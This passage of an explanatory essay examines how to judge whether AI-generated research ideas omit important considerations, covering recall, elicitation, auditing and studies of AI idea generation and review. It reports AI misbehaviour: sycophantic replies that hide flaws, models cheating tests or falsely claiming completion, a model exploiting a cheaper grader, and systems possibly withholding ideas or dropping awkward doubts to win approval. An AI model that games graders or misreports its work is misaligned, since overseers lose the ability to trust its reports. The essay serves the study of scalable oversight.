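# How to tell whether AI-generated research ideas leave out something important

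## What would it mean for a set of research ideas to be complete?

Researchers increasingly ask AI systems for ideas, such as hypotheses to test, objections to an argument, or reasons why an experiment might mislead. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it and then trained further to follow instructions. A competent person can read a list of their ideas and remove the bad ones, but even if every remaining idea is sound, the list may still lack the most important one. Completeness depends on what is missing from the list, and in most research nobody has a full list to compare it with.

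Mint's September 2026 newspaper report *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that, according to the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of the work after a person gives a broad instruction, with that person overseeing it. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company cautions that there is no standard method for producing such figures and that they may rest on AI systems grading AI work. Still, a supervisor who delegates most of a task also delegates much of the thinking about what could be wrong with it.

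### One trial, ten considerations

Suppose a team has tested a new tablet for high blood pressure. Two hundred patients took the tablet and about as many took a dummy pill. After eight weeks, average blood pressure had fallen further in the tablet group. The team asks an AI system why the conclusion "this tablet lowers blood pressure" might be wrong or need qualifying, and the system gives five ideas: (1) the tablet causes a dry mouth, so patients could guess which group they were in; (2) all the patients were under sixty; (3) eight weeks is too short to show a lasting effect; (4) some patients changed their other medicines halfway through; and (5) the groups differ in size by two people, so nobody can compare their averages.

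A *consideration* is a fact, assumption, objection, hypothesis or line of work that would change what a competent researcher concludes or does next. Four of the five ideas qualify. The last one is a mistake, because averages from groups of slightly different sizes can be compared. *Precision* is the share of a system's ideas that are sound, which is 80 percent here.

Now suppose, as almost never happens in practice, that an infallible referee has written down every sound and relevant consideration about this trial, and that there are ten of them. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of all the sound and relevant ideas that the system produced. Here it is 4/10, or 40 percent. If G is the set of ideas the system generated and S is the set of all sound and relevant ones, then:

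precision = |G ∩ S| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The two fractions have the same numerator but different denominators. The team can count G because G is on the screen, but it can count S only because the example includes a referee.

Recall gives all ten considerations equal weight, though some matter more than others. One of the six that the system missed is that fifty patients on the tablet quit early and the team calculated the average from those who stayed. If people quit because the tablet wasn't helping them, the impressive fall may appear only because they were left out. A list with the other nine considerations but not this one has a recall of 90 percent, yet a team that relied on it could still publish a false result.

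One fix is to weight each consideration by how far it would move the conclusion. If the quitters get a weight of 11 and the other nine considerations get 1 each, the nine-item list scores 9 out of 20, or 45 percent, and a list containing only the quitters scores 55 percent. This ranks the lists correctly, but only because whoever chose the weights already knew about the quitters. Recall also depends on how the considerations are counted, since "Patients quit", "the ones who quit may differ from the ones who stayed" and "the average leaves them out" could be three considerations or one. A claim that a system finds 90 percent of the considerations therefore means little until its author explains how they counted and what the missing tenth would have changed.

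Misses also differ in their cause. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so the team can ask again. Suppose another missing item, the tablet group's higher starting blood pressure, turns up in about three runs out of ten. If each run has an independent probability p of raising a consideration, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and ten runs, that is about 3 percent. The system missed this item by chance, and running it several more times would probably have turned it up.

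The omission of the quitters may be different. Suppose the system discusses the people in the data but never those who left, whether in this trial, the next one, or a study of a job-training scheme that a third of the trainees quit. This is a *systematic omission*, a kind of consideration that a system keeps leaving out however often someone asks. Here p is zero or negligibly small. At p = 0.0001, there is still a 37 percent chance that ten thousand runs will all miss the point. Systematic omissions also do the most damage, because they recur across projects and asking again only produces more of the same ideas.

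### Research that only thinking can evaluate

In some fields, people eventually correct an incomplete list of research ideas because something fails in practice. For example, a drug goes on sale, it doesn't work, and someone goes back to look at the trial. In other fields, this correction comes too late to help or never comes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished these two kinds of field in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and much of the later discussion relies on his distinction. He wanted to know which parts of alignment research, the attempt to make sure that AI systems behave as people intend, people could safely hand to AI systems.

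Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, there is a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting internet text, and people mainly ask whether it improved. In normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but people can keep correcting their opinions with experiments and mathematical proof. *Conceptual research* is work that neither experiments nor formal proof can do much to settle. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and they can never check their conclusions against a known answer. His central examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate.

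Carlsmith warns against taking "conceptual" as a description of the thinking involved. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it through its predictions and its mathematics. Timing also matters, because a forecast about the next twenty years has a true answer, but nobody knows it when they must decide whether to trust the forecast. Work can also stop being conceptual in this sense. Some claims about how AI systems might deceive their trainers began as pure argument, and researchers can now test versions of them on real models.

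Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, citing how long disagreements in philosophy and politics last. He also thinks alignment research includes a good deal of such research, such as working out how an AI system could become dangerous and building a safety case, which is an overall argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing such hard-to-supervise work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage anything. A safety case that is correct about every danger it lists but omits another would be one such assessment.

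### A millisecond or ten

johnswentworth, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objected that Carlsmith's essay drew the line in the wrong place. In *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his contributions to the forum, he argued that ordinary laboratory science also relies heavily on conceptual thinking, and he gave an example he had run into the week before.

He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from experiments that timed how fast the chemical disappears from the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between two nerve cells. That time is a reabsorption time only if the chemical disappears mainly because cells reabsorb it. He believed that most of it instead drifts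 out of the gap by diffusion. On his account, the 1 millisecond figure is an accurate measurement of diffusion that was mistaken for a reabsorption time.

This is johnswentworth's own reading of the literature, which he hedged, but the example works even if he has the physiology wrong. He asked readers to imagine a scientist, Emma, who trusts only questions that she can test. She would suspect an error, repeat both experiments and get the same two numbers. She would then try other methods and find that most of them agree on about 10 milliseconds. She would probably conclude that biology is messy and that measurements depend on context in surprising ways. None of these steps is foolish, but she never considers that one of the experiments isn't measuring what its authors think it is, though that idea would resolve the puzzle.

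People who miss a consideration tend not to see a gap. The assumption was never written down, so the papers contain no sentence for a reader to doubt, and johnswentworth supposed that the authors hadn't noticed they were making it. He made a related complaint about language models. When he has one summarise a paper, he expects it to repeat the authors' account of their findings, including any misreadings. This is one user's impression, but if it holds generally, the omission is systematic, because a second summary would draw on the same account and repeat the same misreading.

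Carlsmith replied that the example is consistent with his definition. He agreed that coming up with the idea took conceptual thinking, but said it still counts as normal science because an experiment could plausibly test the idea once somebody has proposed it. johnswentworth accepted the definition and restated his worry. If a developer trains an AI system to produce insights that people can verify, he asked, how would anyone verify that the system "is not missing lots of things all the time"? Unlike a reported gap, a report of no gaps gives people nothing to check.

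Put this way, the problem arises on both sides of Carlsmith's line, but it is probably worse on the conceptual side. In the neurotransmitter case, two published numbers disagreed by a factor of ten, which was a clue that somebody had overlooked something. Philosophical arguments and twenty-year forecasts rarely produce such a clear clue.

### Three standards of completeness

The reply that did most to sharpen the question came from Ryan Greenblatt, a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Answering johnswentworth, he suggested that one might hope to train a model so effectively that its considerations cover everything well enough. (Whether training can deliver this is a dispute of its own.) He then named two lower bars. One is that the model brings up the considerations it "knows" about, and the other is that it isn't much worse than human researchers at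 bringing up important ones. That gives three standards:

- *Absolute completeness*: nothing important is missing at all.
- *Completeness relative to the model's knowledge*: the system raises every important consideration it already knows well enough to use.
- *Human-relative completeness*: the system is not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations.

Greenblatt meant "knows" to cover only knowledge that the model can manipulate and use, so a system that can recite a textbook definition of drop-out bias but can't apply it to a trial doesn't know about it in this sense.

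The blood pressure trial shows how the standards can lead to different judgments. The system left out the four considerations below, and the facts about who could have supplied them are invented.

| What the system left out | Could the model use it if someone asked? | Would human trial researchers raise it? | Standards it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty patients quit and the average ignores them | Yes | Yes | All three |
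| The monitors' software rounds readings in a way that only an obscure manual describes | Yes | No | Absolute; relative to the model's knowledge |
| One clinic let tablet patients rest longer before each reading, and nobody wrote this down | No | Yes | Absolute; human-relative |
| The tablet interacts with a common food, and nobody has discovered it | No | No | Absolute only |

Every row counts against absolute completeness, because a single important omission from any source is enough to refute it. If a set of ideas leaves out nothing important, it leaves out nothing important that the model knows or that human researchers would have added, so a system that meets the absolute standard also meets the other two. Meeting a lower standard doesn't establish absolute completeness, and neither lower standard implies the other.

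A test can therefore be informative about one standard and useless for another. For example, the team can test what the model knows by asking it directly whether patients who quit could distort the result. Researchers call this *elicitation*, getting a model to show in its output what it can do or already knows. If the model explains the problem and corrects the average, the team learns that it knew about the problem and failed to raise it unprompted. But questions like this would never turn up the food interaction, however many the team asked, because neither the model nor the people writing the questions know about it.

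A comparison with a panel of trial researchers misses different omissions. It can show that the clinic with the long rests was left out, but not the software fault, because the panel doesn't know about that either. A model that knows far more than the panel could also match it easily while leaving most of that knowledge unused. In the neurotransmitter case, some of the published human sources had apparently made the faulty assumption themselves, so a system that did as well as those sources would have passed a comparison with them and still given the wrong number.

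The human-relative standard also depends heavily on which humans are meant. One specialist working for an afternoon will raise fewer considerations than a whole field will in ten years. Carlsmith sets the bar at top human experts, but experts disagree about which alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose judgement defines the top. He wants AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best people, in the hope that a great deal of such work would eventually reach the right answers. When johnswentworth pressed him about missing insights, he replied that if the system isn't deliberately holding back, the problem looks to him much like getting good suggestions from AI systems in any other science. That answer is reasonable for someone who needs AI researchers to be as good as human ones, but less reassuring for someone who needs to know that a particular safety case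 has left nothing out.

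## Why does checking ideas one by one leave the question open?

johnswentworth's worry about missing insights comes from a difference between two answers that an AI system can give. Suppose he shows it a paper and asks whether the paper lacks a key conceptual piece. If the system names one, he can usually check whether it is right. If it replies "nope, looks good", he wrote, "then I can't verify that the paper is in fact not missing anything".

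"Here is something missing" is a claim about one item. A researcher can compare the item with the paper, and one genuine gap is enough to prove the claim. "Nothing is missing" is a claim about every relevant item that the paper doesn't contain. To confirm it the same way, the researcher would have to go through all of those items, and she has no list of them. With S again for the set of all sound and relevant considerations, and G for the ones somebody has already raised, the two claims are:

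something is missing: at least one member of S is not in G

nothing is missing: every member of S is in G

People can sometimes confirm that a list leaves nothing out. For example, anyone can check a list of American states against the official list of fifty. Research questions rarely come with a complete list to check against.

A system may also reply "looks good" because the paper has no gap, because the system can't detect the gap, or because it is flattering its user. johnswentworth said that he already runs into flattery. When he presents a theory that contains a key confusion, the language model's reply is "all sycophantic" (it tells him what he seems to want to hear) and doesn't mention the confusion. This is one user's experience, but he could recognise the flattery only because he already knew about the confusion.

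### Eight sound considerations

Suppose a company sends 500 dangerous requests to a new chatbot, and the chatbot appears to refuse all of them. Before concluding that it is safe to release, the safety team asks an AI system what could make the test misleading. The system returns eight considerations:

1. All the requests were in English.
2. Each request was a single message, while real users can keep pressing over a long conversation.
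3. Nobody disguised a request, for instance as part of a novel.
4. The requests came from a public collection that the chatbot may have seen in training.
5. The chatbot may have recognised that it was being tested.
6. The program that graded the replies may have counted partial answers as refusals.
7. Five hundred requests are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in ten thousand.
8. The requests covered weapons and drugs but not fraud.

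The team checks all eight and finds them sound, so precision is 100 percent. Recall depends on how many sound considerations exist, which the team doesn't know.

| Sound considerations that exist | Missing from the list | Result of the checks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 sound | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 8 of 8 sound | 89% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 of 8 sound | 50% |
| 80 | 72 | 8 of 8 sound | 10% |

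The third column is the same in every row. Whether "all the requests were in English" is a sound point depends on the requests, and it stays sound whether the system missed nothing or seventy-two other things. If M is the number of missing considerations, then:

recall = 8 / (8 + M)

Checking ideas one by one establishes the 8 but doesn't measure M. M could be 0 or 72 after the team checks three items, and it could still be either after the team checks the other five. A second reviewer would make the 8 more certain, but recall could still be anything from just above zero to 100 percent. Finding a mistake wouldn't narrow that range, because 7 / (7 + M) covers it too. Some statistical methods can put limits on M, but they compare several searches with one another rather than check single ideas.

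Financial auditors have a rule about this in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the standard, an auditor who suspects that a company has left items out of an account must sample from a source that includes the omitted items. Checking the recorded items, even all of them, wouldn't reveal the omissions. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

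This works because shipping goods from a warehouse usually creates paperwork, whatever the bookkeeper does. However thoroughly the safety team checks the eight items, it has no obvious equivalent of the shipping documents, because a consideration that nobody thought of leaves no record.

### The system chose the sample

Even if all eight ideas are good, the team can't conclude that the system probably did well on whatever they couldn't see. They would need a different kind of sample for that, because the system chose these eight ideas itself. Similarly, if a student writes her own eight-question exam and answers every question correctly, her teacher learns that she knows eight things and is good at picking questions she can answer, but not whether she knows the whole syllabus.

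If the teacher had drawn the eight questions at random from the syllabus, a perfect score would be strong evidence that the student knew most of it. A student who knew only half the syllabus would have about a 0.4 percent chance (0.5^8) of answering all eight. The safety team could make a similar inference if it could draw eight considerations at random from all that exist and found every one on the system's list. But the eight it checked came from the list, so it was certain to find them there.

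The rate does support the narrower prediction that the next idea from the same system on a similar question will probably be sound too, though even that is uncertain. If each idea independently had only a 69 percent chance of being sound, the system would still produce eight sound ideas in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how far a good-looking set of results can mislead its users. They studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit, who had just under 40,000 documents and an IBM program, STAIRS, that could find any document containing chosen words. Two lawyers wrote requests, two paralegals turned them into searches, and they kept revising until the lawyer who wrote the request stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed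 the search had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then calculated the real figures for 40 requests. Precision averaged 79 percent and recall 20 percent. To estimate recall, they took random samples from parts of the database that seemed likely to hold relevant material but that the searches hadn't returned. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Because the samples didn't cover the whole database, the true recall may have been lower.

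The lawyers knew the case well and judged individual documents with almost perfect consistency, but they misjudged the documents they hadn't seen, which differed from the ones they had. One request concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with some names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", so the search missed their documents. Most of the documents it returned were relevant, but they were a poor guide to the rest.

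Search technology has changed a great deal since 1985, so the 20 percent figure is a poor guide to how much a current language model would miss. The lawyers' overconfidence is the more useful finding. The safety team is in a worse position than the lawyers were, because nobody can take a random sample of ideas that no one has had. Blair and Maron could sample the missed documents, which were in the same database as the others, and their study still took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

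Good ideas might still be indirect evidence of a thorough search, since a capable system may be both accurate and thorough. But the team could rely on this only if it knew that precision and recall rise together in similar systems, and it could learn that only from cases where somebody had measured recall. Precision can also rise as recall falls, as when a cautious system lists only the ideas it is most sure of and leaves out many others. In more than half of the lawyers' requests, precision was above 80 percent while recall was 20 percent or less.

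### Five hundred refusals from the wrong program

Suppose the safety team acts on all eight considerations. It translates the requests, disguises them, spreads them over long conversations, adds thousands of new ones and has people read the replies. The chatbot again appears to refuse everything, so the evidence looks much stronger than the original 500 refusals.

But a ninth consideration was that the team tested the chatbot behind a separate filter, which the company plans to remove before release. The filter receives every request first, blocks dangerous ones and sends back a polite refusal. Every refusal in both rounds of testing came from the filter, so the team has learned nothing about how the chatbot itself responds to dangerous requests.

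The ninth consideration undermines all the other work because that work assumed, without saying so, that the chatbot wrote the refusals. Testing more languages and more requests produced more results that the same fact could overturn. If the team had also run some tests on a copy of the chatbot without the filter, the omission would have spoiled only part of the evidence. An omission is most harmful when many points seem independent but rely on the same unexamined assumption.

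Suppose that after all this work the team gives each of the eight concerns a 1 percent chance of still spoiling the result, and treats them as independent. Its confidence in the test is then 0.99^8, or about 92 percent. This assumes there are no faults outside the list. If there is a 30 percent chance of an unlisted fault that would make the test worthless, the team's confidence should be about 0.92 × 0.7, or 65 percent. Further work on the eight concerns could never raise it above 70 percent.

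Some omissions matter less than this. As in the blood pressure trial, recall and the results of checking the eight listed items are the same whether the missing item is trivial or fatal.

### Single ideas are hard to judge too

So far the argument has assumed that the team can at least tell whether each idea is sound. That is reasonable for a short factual point such as "all the requests were in English", but optimistic for a proposed research project.

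Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well expert opinions of an idea hold up once someone carries it out. The ideas came from their earlier study, in which experts had scored proposals by human researchers and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, that is, of wording and organising the instructions given to them. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one idea, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system, without revealing the source. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Finally, 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

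The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone carried out the research, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though these differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was significant on every measure. The early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas,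 where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas.

The written comments help explain the fall. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Reviewers who saw the finished project noticed that it used inadequate comparison methods, needed too much computing time or barely improved on something simpler. Si and colleagues report that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked several of these weaknesses. Checking a single proposal therefore raises the same problem of omission, because a reviewer who calls it sound is claiming that it has no serious flaws, including ones the reviewer didn't think of.

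The study covers one narrow kind of research and an AI model that newer ones have since surpassed, so the size of the drop may differ in other fields or with newer models. The reviewers' difficulty in judging untested proposals depends less on which model wrote them.

Since 103 hours per idea is too long for routine use, a team might ask AI systems to do the checking. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested twelve language models on this task. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about how sound the methods were. They used a model to turn each paper into a proposal containing the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. By the reviewers' scores, 641 of these proposals were sound and 458 were not. Each tested model then had to say whether the planned experiments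 could properly test the hypothesis.

With ordinary instructions, the models on average approved 91.8 percent of the sound proposals and 74.0 percent of the unsound ones. In this collection, that means about 37 percent of the approved proposals were unsound. Ho and colleagues also tried strict instructions to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9 percent, but approval of sound ones fell to 36.2 percent. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

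These labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers and may have marked a method down because of results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study doesn't establish how well human experts can do at this task, so it can't show that people would check proposals better.

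The models could reject proposals with obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. It did much worse on the subtler flaws of real papers. One proposal claimed that a speech-processing system would save computing power by learning from sound and video together but needing only one of them in use. The plan didn't include any measure of how much computing power the system used. GPT-5.4 identified this as an important omission but still rated the proposal as highly sound.

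## Would better training or a more capable model settle it?

A developer could try to train the system to leave less out. The hopeful argument starts from the fact that people can often recognise a good idea once someone states it, even if they would never have thought of it.

The usual method would be reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the chatbot test, the grader could add one point for each sound consideration and subtract one for each mistake. A list of the eight considerations scores 8, and a list that also mentions the filter scores 9. The grader needn't have thought of the filter beforehand, because she only has to check whether it is a sound consideration when she reads it. Each omission lowers the score by one point, so the complete list gets the highest score, and a model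 that is good enough at getting points will leave nothing out.

### Three objections to the hopeful argument

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, johnswentworth accepted this argument for highly capable AI, provided people can verify all the progress that matters. He doubted that it works for roughly human-level systems with a realistic amount of training. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If the model mentions the filter once in 100,000 answers and writes 10,000 answers during training, there is a 90 percent chance that it never mentions the filter. In that case the grader never awards the ninth point, so training never reinforces mentioning the filter.

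He also objected that heavy reinforcement learning tends to make models exploit the reward, and he expected this to get worse as models become more capable. A model that earns a point per consideration could split one into three, or add trivial ones that are hard to fault. Bowkis and colleagues cite extreme cases from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because impossible tasks leave a model no honest way to succeed. But a model that has run out of good ideas and still earns points for more is in a similar position.

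His third objection is that nobody can tell whether the training was good enough. If the model's score levels off at 8, the grader knows no more about what is missing than the team did after checking its eight ideas. When Greenblatt said he hoped the training would be thorough enough, johnswentworth replied that "hope" is a good general term for plans that rely on an unverifiable assumption. Greenblatt thought the problem was only somewhat worse here than in other fields, because feedback on this kind of work is harder to get.

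### Is this different from other sciences?

Carlsmith compared the problem to asking an AI system for a new neural network design that makes training more efficient. Researchers could test any design it suggested, but it might not mention the best one. He wanted reasons why alignment research would be harder to automate than other research, and general pessimism about reinforcement learning applies to biology too. johnswentworth roughly agreed, but added that if heavy reinforcement learning can't produce good conceptual thinkers, some other method will have to, and the resulting systems may be quite unlike today's language models. Carlsmith accepted that this could undermine some of his essay's assumptions, but thought it still gave no reason to expect alignment to be harder to automate than other research.

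Carlsmith's argument is fairly strong for the human-relative standard, since companies will have commercial reasons to build AI systems that miss fewer things than human scientists do. But an omission can do far more harm in safety research than in network design. If an AI system fails to suggest the best network design, researchers can use the second-best one and lose some efficiency, whereas if it fails to mention the filter, the company releases a chatbot that nobody has tested.

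Another commenter pointed out that companies can eventually judge research into making AI more capable by measures such as revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Carlsmith basically agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. His comparison with other sciences also assumes that the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, since one that was could perform well in training and still leave out important points.

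### Training a model to plan experiments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this kind of training on alignment research. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a research proposal and asked for a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from two programmes for new alignment researchers. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert, writing a report on each plan and scoring it.

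Ye and Benton used Opus's scores as the reward for training Haiku, whose plans improved by 18 points after on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a model's answers become very similar to one another, so Ye and Benton stopped the training by hand.

Human experts could hardly grade 100,000 plans, so Ye and Benton also tried a cheaper grader, Haiku itself, using the instructions they had written for Opus. Opus's scores for the plans rose at first but fell within a few hundred training steps, because Haiku was learning to exploit the cheaper grader's mistakes. At its best, this method achieved 39 percent of the 18-point gain. Ye and Benton then collected new reports from Opus at regular intervals and trained the cheaper grader to reproduce them. This achieved the whole gain with a tenth as many grades from Opus.

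These results suggest that johnswentworth was too pessimistic about what reinforcement learning can do when developers keep correcting the grader, although the exploitation he predicted did occur. But they provide little evidence about omissions, because Opus's score was the only measure of success. Opus could mark a plan down for a missing consideration only if it noticed the omission. Haiku achieved "the whole gain" in the sense that it did as well as it had when Opus graded everything, and Opus may have missed the same considerations each time.

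Reinforcement learning may also narrow the range of what a model finds over many attempts. *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* (Ericsson, 2025) describes a study of models trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models were better at solving problems in a few attempts, but the original models often solved a wider range when given many attempts.

Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Training might raise the chance of solving a common kind of problem from 50 to 95 percent, and lower the chance of solving a rare kind from 2 to 0.1 percent. If each model gets one attempt at each problem, the trained one does much better overall. With 200 attempts at the rare problem, the original model has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once, and the trained model only 18 percent. If an important consideration is like the rare problem, training could improve the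 typical list of ideas while making that consideration harder to find. Ericsson's account is second-hand and dates from May 2025, so it may not describe current training methods.

### Omissions that reviewers don't notice

Using human experts as graders wouldn't remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes research look correct to the people who judge it, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they don't notice. The argument applies especially well to omissions, because a reviewer can't penalise one unless she thinks of the missing point herself.

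Imagine that a model's research reports contain 100 omissions. In 80 cases the report fails to mention a missing control group, which reviewers notice 90 percent of the time. In the other 20 it fails to mention a hidden assumption, which they notice 10 percent of the time. Suppose training reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers notice:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
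| Missing control groups | 80 | 8 |
| Hidden assumptions | 20 | 18 |
| Omissions that reviewers notice | 74 | 9 |
| Omissions that reviewers don't notice | 26 | 17 |

The reports have improved, but omissions that reviewers notice have fallen by 88 percent, while those they miss have fallen by only 35 percent. Reviewers used to catch about three quarters of the omissions and now catch about a third, so a team that measured progress by its reviewers' complaints would greatly overestimate it.

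Training could also increase unnoticed omissions. If reviewers score a confident report higher than one that raises an awkward doubt, the model will learn to leave the doubt out. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI systems to be stronger. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human researchers rarely make, which reviewers may not know to look for. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model taking it.

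Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a developer could solve this by asking reviewers to grade breadth directly. They use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough. To judge this, a reviewer has to compare the existing research with research that nobody has done. If she is wrong about which areas matter, training on her grades will produce research that looks broad to her but may still omit important areas.

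Bowkis and colleagues support their claim about human judgement with an example from the history of science. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, although they had little evidence for it. They eventually gave up this belief because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could wait for that correction without serious harm, but a mistaken safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

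More capable models would probably raise more of the considerations that today's models miss, but they may also create more to consider. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable AI can design more elaborate experiments, which are harder to evaluate, and that a more capable misaligned system has more ways to cause harm. A safety assessment would have to cover those additional ways. A new model could find everything its predecessor missed and still leave out a larger share of what matters, because there is more to find.

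### Substitute tasks with known answers

If people can't grade the real task reliably, a developer can train the system on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier one is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two require similar knowledge. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a system could become excellent at predicting their results and remain poor at designing a better test. The developer can't directly measure how well the skill has carried over unless someone can grade the real task.

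Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose studying the problem on substitute tasks where somebody knows the answer. One kind is easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else. In the blood pressure trial, for instance, people with no medical training could use an AI system to look for flaws, and a trial specialist could then check what they missed. The other kind is a research problem that scientists solved after the AI system's training data ends. Researchers could give the system the notes, code and early drafts from such a project and compare how well it and human researchers continue the work.

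These tasks could show whether a training method reduces omissions where people can count them, which is much better evidence than a rising approval score. The count would still depend on what the specialist knows or what the field has discovered since, so a perfect result would be stronger evidence that the ideas include everything important that humans know of than that they include everything important. We also wouldn't know whether the method works as well on problems that nobody has solved.

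### When would repeated training find everything?

Suppose a developer could grade ideas perfectly and train for as long as she liked. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) worked out mathematically when such a process would find every valid idea. In each round of their model, an AI system generates N candidate ideas, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, the accepted ideas go into a store, and the developer retrains the system using the store.

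Let Qₜ(k) be the probability that a single attempt in round t produces the idea k. If the number of valid ideas is finite and the store contains no invalid ideas at the start, four conditions together guarantee that the system will eventually find them all, with probability 1:

1. The store never loses a valid idea.
2. Every valid idea that the system hasn't yet found keeps a large enough chance of appearing. Its chance in round t is 1 − (1 − Qₜ(k))^N, and these chances must add up to infinity over an endless series of rounds.
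3. The verifier accepts each valid idea with a probability that never falls below some fixed level above zero.
4. The verifier never accepts an invalid idea.

The second condition requires more than some chance of appearing in every round. An idea with a 1 percent chance in every round meets it, because 1 percent added up forever is infinite. An idea whose chance starts at 10 percent and halves each round doesn't, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to only 20 percent. There is at least an 80 percent probability that this idea never appears.

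The third and fourth conditions are realistic in formal mathematics, where a computer program can check proofs, but much less so in conceptual research. Avestimehr and colleagues give the example of scientific hypotheses that would take years to test. They say the probability of accepting the most novel ones may be close to zero, which makes discovery without human help essentially impossible. Ho and colleagues' models approved 74 percent of unsound proposals under ordinary instructions, which suggests that current AI verifiers also fail the fourth condition badly.

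A fixed error rate also does more damage as the search goes on. Suppose 90 percent of a system's candidates are invalid, and the verifier accepts 1 percent of those and 80 percent of the valid ones. Early on, when 9 percent of candidates are valid and new, about 11 percent of additions to the store are invalid (0.009 out of 0.081, not counting repeats of known ideas). Later, when only 0.1 percent of candidates are valid and new, about 92 percent of additions are invalid. The last few missing considerations would be far outnumbered by false ones, and retraining on those false ones could lead the system to produce more.

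### How early finds can crowd out later ones

Retraining can also break the second condition even when the verifier is perfect. In the simplest version of Avestimehr and colleagues' model, the probability of producing an idea x changes after each round as follows:

Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x) · exp(η sₜ(x)) / Zₜ

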